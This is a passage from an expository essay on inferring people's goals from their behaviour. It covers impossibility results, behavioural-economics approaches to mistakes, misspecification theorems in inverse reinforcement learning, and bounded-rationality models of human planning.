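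One objection to the conjecture is that the man's brain may really contain a goal and a planning process, in which case the shortest program for his behaviour may be one that runs this process on this goal. The reasonable pair would then be as simple as any other, and each degenerate pair would have to include it to reproduce his behaviour. This would refute the conjecture but help a machine very little, since the degenerate and reversed pairs would still be only a few instructions longer. The objection also assumes that the brain separates goals from planning. If his behaviour comes from a mix of habits and drives, the shortest program for it may contain no goal that anyone would recognise.

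Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time need not penalise the greedy pair. Its planner could run the whole policy once for each action it compares, but a planner that can read the reward function's program can recognise that the function rewards whatever π prescribes, and then run π only once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the three degenerate pairs, but other absurd pairs can divide the policy's complexity between the two parts in any proportion.

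### Asking the person, or looking inside

Telling the machine that he wishes he went to bed earlier would not, on its own, reveal the man's goals, because talking is also something he does, and a complete policy already includes everything he would say. The greedy explanation is that he wants to say this, and the reversed explanation is that he wants to be exhausted and says the opposite. To learn from his words, the machine has to assume that they are a better guide to his goals than his bedtime is.

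Most people would accept that assumption in his case. It is harder to defend as a general rule, because people also say things to be polite or to make a good impression. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values, and that people tend to overlook their own biases.

There is some evidence that people recognise their mistakes when they can reconsider. In a laboratory experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid participants to report which axioms of choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed. Many revised the choice to fit the axiom, which gives an observer evidence from their behaviour as well as their statements. But to conclude that the first choice was the mistake,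 the observer still has to assume that people choose better when they reconsider.

Another possibility is to examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds very strong cards, Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to call, which ends the hand. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think his confidence means he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites here. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

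### Adding assumptions and learning the biases

People can work out each other's goals, and they often agree on what they are. The theorem applies to human observers as well as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. These assumptions, which they call normative, concern which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and no observation could establish them. They compare this with David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be the case.

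People's writing contains many judgements about which actions are mistakes, so a language model trained on it could in principle supply them to a machine. The model might classify the late nights as a lapse of self-control, as many writers would. The machine's designer would still need a reason to trust those judgements and a way to choose between them when writers disagree.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how far a machine can get with weak assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and combined this with one of two further assumptions:

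- *Some rewards are known.* The machine first watches the person in tasks where it knows what she wants. It learns how she plans, including her mistakes, and uses this to infer her goals in other tasks.
- *The person is close to optimal.* The machine starts with a model of a perfect planner. It then adjusts the planner and the reward functions together until they fit her behaviour.

Shah and colleagues simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One simulated person planned perfectly and five had biases. Two were impatient, one of whom walked into temptations he hadn't foreseen, while the other took long detours to avoid them. The third saw only nearby rewards, the fourth underestimated the risk of slipping off course, and the fifth overestimated it. Each of the six also had a version that made random errors. A neural network learned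 the planner from 8,000 demonstrations, and the first method supplied the rewards for 7,000 of them. For each method, the researchers calculated what share of the maximum reward a machine would earn by pursuing the goals it had inferred.

| How the machine modelled the person | Average share of the greatest possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
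| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Planner learned without either assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without a starting point, the machine could not distinguish someone seeking a reward from someone avoiding its opposite.

Learning the planner reduced performance, because the neural network could only approximate good planning. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning algorithm that assumed optimality earned 98.1 per cent of the greatest possible reward, compared with 86.9 per cent for the planner learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases.

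The detailed results favour learning more than that conclusion suggests. For the six simulated people who made no random errors, the exact algorithm averaged about 96 per cent and the learned planner about 87. For the six who did, the exact algorithm averaged 48 per cent and the learned planner 92. An exact algorithm that allowed for random errors might have closed much of this second gap.

The experiment used only simulated people, and they fit its assumptions. Each had the same bias in every task, whereas the man who can't get to bed may be very disciplined with money. The simulated people were also close enough to optimal for the second method to work. That method would be least reliable for habits in which a person nearly always goes wrong.

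People who are still learning a task raise a similar problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) analyses an observer who watches a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per decision shrinks towards zero with practice. In general, the learner's behaviour reveals only which action she prefers in each state, not how the other actions compare, because her mistakes need not follow a pattern. If the observer assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, the error in the inferred reward function has a limit that depends on how often she visits each state. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would need to know exactly how good every action is, which someone who is still learning does not.

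### The same problem in economics

Economists traditionally judge what is good for people by what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference, which assumes that people choose correctly. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, show that even when people do choose correctly, their choices may not reveal what is good for them. Suppose a woman shares her money whenever she has the chance. She may enjoy sharing, or she may do it only to avoid feeling guilty. In the second case, her well-being might be 5 if she has no opportunity to share, 3 if she shares, and 1 if she could share but doesn't. She would then share at every opportunity, even though she would be happier without the opportunity. Because she makes the same choices in both cases, they can't show whether the opportunity to share is good for her.

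Since economists need further assumptions anyway, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose choosing ones that make it possible to observe mistakes. Their method has three steps:

1. Find bets that reveal what a person believes, given a modest assumption about what she wants.
2. Compare her beliefs with the true probabilities.
3. If they differ, look for a theory of her mistake that also explains her behaviour elsewhere, and use it to infer her preferences.

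Suppose a fair coin has come up heads six times in a row, and a woman can bet on the next toss. If she bets on heads and the coin lands heads, she has a 55 per cent chance of winning a dollar. If she bets on tails and it lands tails, she has a 45 per cent chance. Her overall chance of winning is therefore 27.5 per cent with heads and 22.5 per cent with tails. If she bets on tails, and wants the dollar equally however the coin lands, she must believe that tails is at least 55 per cent likely. After six tails in a row, she bets on heads. The natural explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a result is "due" when it hasn't come up for a while.

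This mistake helps reveal her tastes. After six heads, she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she asks for the reverse. Each time she asks for blueberries on the result she wrongly thinks is more likely, so she prefers blueberries. An economist who insisted that she was rational would have to suppose that her taste in fruit, or in bets, changes with the previous flips.

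The method is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because it adds a normative assumption that hardly anyone would dispute, namely that the woman values money equally whether the coin shows heads or tails. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge in a note that such assumptions may involve value judgements, but reply that standard economics also depends on assumptions that choices cannot confirm.

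Other cases need more controversial assumptions. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who wants and expects to give birth without anaesthetics, but asks for them during labour. One explanation for her wrong prediction is that she couldn't imagine the pain in advance, in which case her later choice is the better guide to her welfare. Another is that she lacked the self-control to carry out what she really wanted, in which case her earlier preference is the better guide. Because these explanations lead to opposite advice, Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour on which the two make different predictions.

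The man who stays up late presents the same difficulty. If he bets every morning that he will be asleep by eleven, and loses every time, he is plainly wrong about his future behaviour. The lost bets don't show whether he should go to bed or stop planning to. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) assumes that mistakes caused by cognitive limitations disappear once a person has experienced the options. On that assumption, if he has tried both early and late nights and still chooses late ones, he prefers them. Anyone who thinks he has a bad habit will reject the assumption.

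Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid separating goals from mistakes by defining welfare in terms of choices, which may conflict. An option x is unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of circumstances that affect only how she chooses and not what she gets, such as the time of the choice, the wording or the default option. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, the rule doesn't rank them.

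The resulting ranking can never be circular. Suppose that x were unambiguously better than y, y than z, and z than x. If the person were offered all three, she could not choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available, yet she has to choose something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their rule ranks as many options as possible without overruling a choice. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents the rule as a way to respect choice without relying on assumptions about people's underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify.

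The rule gives no answer for the man. At noon he would choose an early night, but at eleven in the evening he chooses the videos, so neither option is unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude some choices, such as those made in the heat of the moment, but they acknowledge that choice patterns alone cannot determine which of two conflicting choices to exclude. One person may trust the noon choice because the man is free of temptation then, while another may trust the later one because only then does he fully appreciate what he would be giving up. A machine that excludes neither choice has no grounds for switching off his videos or for recommending more of them.

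## What a wrong model of the person does to the inferred goal

A machine cannot work out from behaviour alone how a person's goals lead to her actions, so its designer has to assume a model of the person. Researchers call a mismatch between this model and the person's real behaviour misspecification. Some mismatch is inevitable, because nobody can describe human decisions exactly. If a small mismatch causes only a small error in the inferred goal, better psychology will steadily lead to better machines. But if a small mismatch can reverse the inferred goal, even a very good model may be unsafe to rely on. Theorists have proved results on both sides, which differ mainly in how strange a person's reward function can be.

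### Two standards of robustness

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly when a wrong human model still leads to the right goal. The person has a true reward function R\*, and her real way of choosing, g, turns it into the behaviour g(R\*). The learner assumes a different human model, f, and looks for a reward function R′ that would produce the same behaviour under f, so that f(R′) = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate assume that the learner has unlimited data and knows her policy exactly. They call f robust to g if every R′ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R\*. They also require that f would give an equivalent reward function if it were correct, and that g never produces behaviour that is impossible under f.

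They use two standards of equivalence. Under the lenient standard, R′ and R\* must have the same optimal policies in the environment where the learner watched the person. Under the strict standard, they must rank all policies in the same order. Suppose coffee, tea and water are worth 3, 2 and 0 to the office worker, and a robot infers 3, 0 and 2. The inferred values meet the lenient standard because coffee still ranks first. But if the robot cannot work the coffee machine, it will bring her water when she would rather have tea.

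Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when a combination of the following changes turns one into the other:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- moving reward earlier or later, in amounts that cancel out after discounting (potential shaping);
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

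### What each standard model can withstand

The table gives their results for the three usual human models, assuming that the learner has the right discount factor and transition probabilities.

| Assumed human model | Best policies still right | Full ranking still right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | only if the model is exactly correct | not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann rationality | if the person's most frequent action is always the best one | if only β is wrong |
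| Maximum causal entropy | no simple condition | if only the weight on variety is wrong |

If a learner assumes that a person behaves optimally and she takes a suboptimal action, the learner looks for a reward function that makes this action optimal. Any such function has different optimal policies from the true one. Even if she does behave optimally, the learner observes only her best actions and gets no information about how she would rank the others.

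Boltzmann rationality does much better under the lenient standard. The person's choices need not follow the Boltzmann formula. In every situation, she only has to take each action sometimes and the best one most often. Suppose the office worker chooses coffee half the time, water 30 per cent and tea 20 per cent, perhaps because the tea is on a high shelf. The learner correctly puts coffee first but wrongly ranks water above tea. If she chose water most often, the learner would get her favourite wrong too. The woman who snacks on eight evenings out of ten but wants to stop also fails the condition, because her most frequent choice isn't the best one.

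An error in β only rescales the rewards, so it is harmless in the environment where the learner watched the person, but it can change a robot's choice elsewhere. In the earlier example, the office worker's use of the back corridor implied a spill penalty of about 46 if β was 1 and about 32 if β was 3, with the reward for a delivery fixed at 10. Both estimates make the corridor the better route. But if the chance of a collision in the hallway falls from 10 to 7 per cent, a robot that uses a penalty of 46 will stay in the corridor, while one that uses 32 will switch to the hallway.

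Maximum causal entropy looks similar to Boltzmann rationality, but under it a person can choose the worse option more often than the better one. Suppose a woman chooses between two canteens. The first serves a single dish worth 1 to her, and the second serves three dishes worth 0.5 each. Under maximum causal entropy, the second canteen has a value of 0.5 + ln 3, or about 1.6, because the formula adds a bonus for variety. She would go there on about 65 per cent of days, even though the first canteen has the better meal. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality would wrongly conclude that the second canteen has the better food.

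### Errors about patience and about the world

None of the three models can withstand an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. To see how such an error misleads a learner, take a person with a discount factor of 0.7 who can have an item worth 6 now or one worth 10 in two steps:

1. To her, the later item is worth 10 × 0.7² = 4.9 now, so she takes the early one.
2. The learner knows that the later item is worth 10 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9. It calculates 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 and concludes that the early item must be worth at least 8.1.
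3. Suppose it settles on 9.5, which fits her choice perfectly.
4. Later, the wait falls to one step. She would now wait, because 10 × 0.7 = 7 is more than 6. The learner compares 10 × 0.9 = 9 with 9.5 and takes the early item for her.

Correcting the discount factor afterwards would not help, because 7 is also less than 9.5. More observation would help in this case, since data that also showed her waiting for one step would have ruled out any estimate above 9. But Skalse and Abate's theorem also covers a learner with complete information about what the person would do.

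Skalse and Abate (2024) explain why in a follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using potential shaping. Suppose two travellers can each go straight to work or stop at a café on the way. The first gets a reward of 5 for going straight and nothing for the café. The second has the same rewards, plus 900 for entering the café and a loss of 1,000 for leaving it. If both have a discount factor of 0.9, the additions cancel out, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, and the two travellers behave identically.

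A learner that assumes a factor of 0.89 must therefore draw the same conclusion about both travellers. But at 0.89, the additions come to 900 − 890 = 10. The café is now better by 5 under the second traveller's reward function, while going straight is better by 5 under the first's, so no single conclusion can be right for both. Judging the result by the travellers' own factor of 0.9 doesn't solve the problem, because some reward functions that the learner cannot tell apart at 0.89 imply different choices at 0.9. The problem remains however small the gap between the two factors, because the additions can be as large as we like.

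The theorem allows every possible reward function, including ones that few real people have, such as gaining 900 by entering a café and losing 1,000 by leaving it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a designer might avoid the problem by excluding strange reward functions, provided the true one is not among them. In the extreme case where only a single event carries any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best, so an error in it does no harm.

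The result still matters in practice because designers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and studies that estimate how much people discount the future disagree widely. There may be no correct factor, because no constant factor fits hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over a short delay and more slowly after that. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite extensive evidence that people discount this way.

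Errors about how the world works cause the same kind of problem. Suppose that people who try to step right on an icy square land directly to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One person gets a reward of 1 from each result. Another gets −1 from the straight step and 2 from each diagonal one. Both average 1, so they behave identically on ice, and a learner that models the ground as dry cannot tell them apart. But on dry ground, where every step goes straight, the first person would want to step right and the second would not.

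### How large the error can be

In their first paper, Skalse and Abate classed two reward functions as either equivalent or not, which did not distinguish trivial errors from disastrous ones. Their follow-up measures the size of the error and shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not always lead to a nearly correct ranking of policies, although they had presumed it would.

Comparing the numbers in two reward functions directly would be misleading. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but changing 0.001 to −0.001 can reverse it. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance called STARC, which is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. When the distance is small, optimising one function is guaranteed to do little harm as measured by the other. Most pairs of reward functions are almost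 unrelated, with a distance of about 0.5.

If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, it is provably impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5 in the inferred goal. In the worst case, it may be no closer to the true goal than one picked at random.

Another of their theorems applies to every continuous human model, meaning one in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, such as Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy. For any such model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can move the inferred reward function by a distance close to 1. For example, someone with a β of 1 chooses tea 50.1 per cent of the time if tea is worth 0.004 more to her than coffee, and 49.9 per cent of the time if coffee is worth 0.004 more. Even in a record of 10,000 choices, chance typically shifts the observed share by about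 half a percentage point, so the learner could easily get her preference backwards.

This case is less alarming than it looks, because someone who is almost indifferent loses almost nothing when the learner gets her preference backwards. STARC measures error relative to the gap in value between a person's best and worst policies, so it treats a reversal as the largest possible error however narrow the gap is. The theorem still holds if rewards are required to be large, since both drinks could be worth about 100 to her and still differ by 0.004. The discount result is more serious, because the two travellers do care which way they go.

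Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning faces a serious challenge as a way to learn what people want. They recommend inspecting learned reward functions carefully, combining behaviour with other evidence, and developing algorithms that allow for a wrong model of the person. A machine that only has to imitate the person is less affected. They also note that they analyse the worst case, where a single pair of reward functions can defeat a guarantee. A learner that knew which reward functions were likely might do well most of the time.

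### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion earlier, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also proved a worst-case result. They represent the unknown part of the reward function as one or more numbers, θ. The learner picks the θ that makes the observed behaviour most probable under its model of the human.

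For an example of the worst case, suppose a person can set a dimmer switch anywhere from 0 to 1, and θ is the brightness she likes. She follows the learner's model except for one quirk: if she likes near-darkness, she greatly overvalues a tiny band of settings at full brightness. The learner sees her choose full brightness once and concludes that she likes bright rooms. The band can be so narrow that her overall behaviour almost matches the model's predictions. Hong and colleagues prove that such a quirk is possible for any human model and any set of observations, provided that actions vary continuously. They consider it unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the actions the learner sees.

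Their main theorem gives conditions that exclude such quirks. It measures the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is larger the worse the model predicts the person's choices. D is an average over the situations that she actually gets into. The theorem assumes that only one value of θ fits her behaviour best and that the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, this means that if an action becomes less attractive as θ grows, it never becomes more attractive again. With unlimited data, a short argument then limits the error:

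1. The learner chooses θ′, the value at which its model fits her behaviour best.
2. By log-concavity, the fit gets worse on either side of θ′. At the true value θ\*, a distance d away, the average log-probability of her choices is lower by at least (c/2)d², where c measures how sharply the fit worsens.
3. With θ\*, the model's fit falls short of a perfect description of her behaviour by exactly D. No value of θ can fit better than a perfect description, so θ\* is at most D below the best fit.
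4. Therefore (c/2)d² ≤ D, or d² ≤ 2D/c.

Halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the squared error in the goal. The limit is useful only if c is not too small. Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid on which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Hong and colleagues also show that D is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. The apparent conflict with Skalse and Abate arises because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the behaviour, which excludes pairs like the two travellers. The limit can also be very loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 10 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is 36, whereas D is only about 0.37 for a person who chooses an option 90 per cent of the time when the model predicts 50 per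 cent.

Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases more than one reward function fits the data, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between numbers, because two reward functions can be close by that measure but rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues themselves list the assumption of a unique reward function and the distance measure among their limitations. Their theorem is most convincing when the designer already knows the form of the goal and needs to estimate only a few numbers.

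In one experiment, a simulated person on a small grid could go past lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. The learner had to infer the value of the goal, which was 3. In some runs, the person underestimated the 30 per cent chance of slipping in an unintended direction, and in others she was short-sighted. In another experiment, a simulated pilot had to land a spacecraft in the video game Lunar Lander, and the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some pilots misjudged the power of the engines, and others were still learning to fly. In both experiments, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in what the learner inferred.

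Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The people tended not to account properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a nearly perfect human pilot and mixed in more and more of the imitation program. As the model became more like the real pilots, its estimate of the pad's position improved, and small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the estimate.

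This evidence is encouraging but limited. The learner had only one number to find, and the game's rules defined success. The demonstrators came from the researchers' own lab community. The model also improved by moving straight towards the pilots' recorded behaviour, whereas a psychologist who corrects one bias may leave others in place.

### Biases as evidence

A learner that knows a person's biases can infer more about her goals from her biased behaviour than it could from perfect behaviour. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) demonstrated this with simulated people. They started with the equation that a perfect planner uses to calculate the value of each situation, and changed one part at a time. Changing the transition probabilities produced people who were too optimistic or who overestimated their control over chance events. Changing the rewards produced people who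 minded losses more than they enjoyed gains. Other changes produced random errors, short-sightedness, and a tendency to judge an experience only by its most intense moment.

They tested these people in 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. The learner knew each person's bias exactly. For every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses, the learner identified the reward function better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one at one or more strengths of the bias.

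Random errors can help an observer infer a person's goal because their frequency indicates how strong a preference is, as with the raters who compared clips. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely.

Short-sightedness can help in a similar way. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave a driver one of four goals, which differed in how much she cared about speed and other features. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her goal. One who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged if she cared little about speed, but if she cared a lot, she left the road to overtake.

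| Steps the driver planned ahead | Typical probability the learner gave to her true goal | Share of possible reward earned by pursuing the inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 94% |
| 5 | 44% | 98% |
| 7 | 25% | 86% |

With four possible goals, 25 per cent is no better than guessing. The last column comes from a different inference method, which produces a single best estimate instead of a probability for each goal.

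These benefits disappear if the learner gets the bias wrong. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality with a β of 10 for people with other biases, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because a larger one was too far away for her to take into account. The learner assumed she had considered both, and concluded that the distant reward could not be worth much more.

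But in many cases, the learner did much better than under Boltzmann rationality even if it assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength. It also did better if it confused two forms of short-sightedness, for example by assuming that a person discounted the future heavily when she planned only a few steps ahead.

Chan and colleagues' results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount factors, because they measured average performance over a limited set of ordinary reward functions, while the theorem describes the worst case over all of them. The results suggest that a designer who knows a person is impatient should include impatience in the human model, even without a reliable estimate of how impatient she is.

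Chan and colleagues say they did not test this on real people because people have a mixture of biases, some of which psychologists may not have discovered. The experimenters would also have no independent record of a person's true reward function to check the result against, and if they asked her, the same biases might affect her answer. The simulations therefore show how much a learner could gain from knowing someone's biases, but not whether researchers can learn real people's biases well enough to get that benefit.

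### Wrong beliefs about the options

A learner can be right about how a person chooses but wrong about the options she was choosing between. The shopper who bought expensive peanuts because she had not noticed the cheaper packet is an example. Freedman and colleagues compared different errors of this kind on four simulated grids with lava. The simulated person always picked the best route she knew of. The robot always assumed that the best possible route was among her options, but sometimes she did not know about it.

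| Did she know the best route? | Routes the robot thought she knew | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | only some of those she really knew | 0.04 |
| Yes | all of those she knew, and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | some of those she knew, and others | −0.001 |
| No | all of those she knew, and others | 0.23 |
| No | some of those she knew, and others | 2.06 |

Regret here is the reward that the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. It can be negative because a false belief can lead to the right goal by luck. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if the person would pick the same route from her real options as from those the robot assumes she has, and if each pair of option sets is as likely as the same pair swapped between person and robot. Every harmful error then has an equally likely mirror image that helps by the same amount.

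The average of 2.06 in the last row comes mostly from a few cases with very high regret, the worst of which reached nearly 25. Such cases can arise when a person picks the best of several bad options and the robot thinks all her other options were better than the one she picked. For instance, a woman knows two cafés, with queues of 15 and 20 minutes, and chooses the one with the shorter queue. If a robot believes she was choosing between that café and three others with no queue, it will infer she enjoys queuing. If it also knew about the 20-minute queue, it would have at least some evidence that she prefers shorter ones.

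Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people had many options, because the robot's list is then more likely to include the options the person really rejected. But a list that is too long can also mislead the robot, as it did with the peanut shopper. In the earlier experiment with a person who considered only routes ending at the goal, the robot also assumed too many options, and its regret was 0.67.

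## Models of people with limited time, memory and knowledge

A designer who wants to do better than treating human mistakes as random error needs to explain why people make them. One explanation is that people can work out only so much. Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI, argued in the 1950s that people are at best boundedly rational. They lack the time, memory and knowledge to find the best option, so they "satisfice", choosing one that is good enough.

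To derive the Boltzmann formula, Jeon and colleagues also started with a person who settles for good enough, but they assumed as little as possible about where her choices fall short of the best. Simon's account suggests that her choices will fall short mainly on hard problems.

### Making the best use of limited thought

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths developed a more exact version of this idea, called resource rationality. On this view, a person makes the best use of limited computation, and many apparent mistakes happen because avoiding them would take more thought than it is worth.

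Suppose a commuter has two roads home that are equally fast on average. Checking the traffic takes her a minute and would save her half a minute on a typical day. She is better off not checking, even though she will then take the slower road about half the time. A learner that assumes she knew about the traffic will attribute those choices to something she likes about the slower road. If roadworks raise the typical saving to ten minutes, resource rationality predicts that she will start checking.

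Boltzmann rationality also predicts fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But it predicts the same error rate whenever the gap in value between two options is the same, whether a person is choosing between sums of money or long sequences of chess moves. Resource rationality predicts more mistakes when choosing between the chess sequences.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend resource rationality as a way to narrow the set of mistakes a learner has to consider. A designer could instead list the known biases, but the list might omit an important one. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner can't infer the biases from behaviour without added assumptions. Resource rationality is one such assumption, and researchers can use it to derive likely mistakes and then check whether people make them. For example, habits save the effort of planning when time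 is short. People may overestimate the chance of extreme events because they judge from a few imagined cases and it is useful to include the extreme ones. They may share false information because checking everything would take too much attention.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this assumption may succeed where a preference for simple explanations failed. It excludes the reversed explanation of the man who stays up watching videos, that he wants to be exhausted and acts against his own wishes, because someone who uses thought well wouldn't use it to defeat his own goals. But it doesn't exclude the explanation that he wants to do what he does, since he then achieves his goal with no wasted effort, so the learner also needs some limit on which goals are plausible. An observer who is free to assume that thinking takes any amount of effort can excuse almost any mistake, so evidence about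 that effort has to come from somewhere other than the mistake.

These models also let a learner give more weight to decisions a person thought about for longer. Several researchers, including Jacob and colleagues (2024), have built assumptions about computation time or complexity into models of human decisions. Each of the detailed models below specifies one main kind of limit.

### False beliefs and temptation

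*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who may be wrong about the facts and may abandon their own plans. The model represents a person's beliefs as probabilities, which she updates as she observes more. It represents her impatience by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the discounting. With k = 1 and the delay in days, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55 now, so she takes 100 dollars today instead. But 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 3.44 now, against 3.23 for 100 dollars in 30 days, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind on day 30 and takes the 100 dollars.

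A person's behaviour also depends on whether she foresees that her preferences will change. A naive planner expects to value her options later as she does now, while a sophisticated planner knows that she will be tempted.

Evans and colleagues' main example is a walk to lunch. Alice heads for a vegetarian café, but on the way she passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the same chain was closer to her starting point, so her route was inefficient whether she wanted the café or a doughnut. Naive planning can explain it. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her and a doughnut 5, that k is 1, and that the near branch, the far branch and the café are 3, 4 and 6 steps away:

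1. At the start, the café is worth 10/7, or 1.43. The near branch is worth 5/4, or 1.25, and the far branch 5/5, or 1. She sets off for the café.
2. At the door of the far branch, a doughnut is worth 5, because there is no delay. The café is still two steps away and is worth 10/3, or 3.33. She goes in.

Beth has similar tastes but is a sophisticated planner. She takes a longer route to the café that avoids the far branch.

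The learner uses Bayes' rule to compute how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting, planning type and random error are, given the route. It infers from Alice's route that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, since otherwise she wouldn't have set out for the café, but not so much more that she could resist the shop.

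The same route can have other explanations if the person may lack information. Alice may not have known that the near branch was open. Beth's detour passes a noodle shop. If that shop is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed until she got there. The learner treats each of these explanations as possible.

A further test used three trips by the same person. Two ended at a doughnut shop, and one followed Beth's route to the café. The learner assigned a probability of 59 per cent to her preferring the café. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as random error.

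Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. This is hardly different from an even split, given the margin of error of seven percentage points, but it shows that people don't simply count visits. Another 120 people were told that the walker knew the facts and were shown earlier trips to the café. When they rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route, they rated temptation highest. People who wrote their own explanations without that background mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the explanations similarly.

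These experiments measure agreement with human observers rather than accuracy, because the walkers were invented and had no true preferences. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than other people's judgement.

### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

A person can also know where everything is but misjudge what her own actions will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that such a person acts almost optimally for the world as she imagines it. A pilot landing a spacecraft who underestimates gravity will fire her engine too late and hit the ground. A learner that assumes she knows the real physics may infer from this that she didn't mind crashing.

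Their method first uses her actions on tasks with known rewards to find the imagined physics that makes those actions most probable under maximum causal entropy. It then uses this imagined physics to interpret her actions when her goal is unknown.

The first stage needs several tasks. If a pilot only ever flew to one landing pad, a belief that every button leads straight to that pad would explain anything she pressed. A belief that fits her flights to nine different pads has to be more realistic. The learning algorithm can also be limited to beliefs in which each action has an effect that some action really could have from the same position.

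In a simulated grid world, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the goals of people with wrong beliefs, but the two-stage method succeeded. Reddy and colleagues also tested a method that learned beliefs and rewards together. It did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, and they connect this gap with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

They then asked 12 people to play the video game Lunar Lander. Like the pilots in Hong and colleagues' later experiment, the players seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed. Using the learner, the researchers found that a slower version of the game explained the players' actions better than the real one. To help the players, the program used the slower game to infer what they expected each button press to do, then chose the action that would come closest to doing that in the real game.

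With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also changed controls more often, making 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which steadied the spacecraft.

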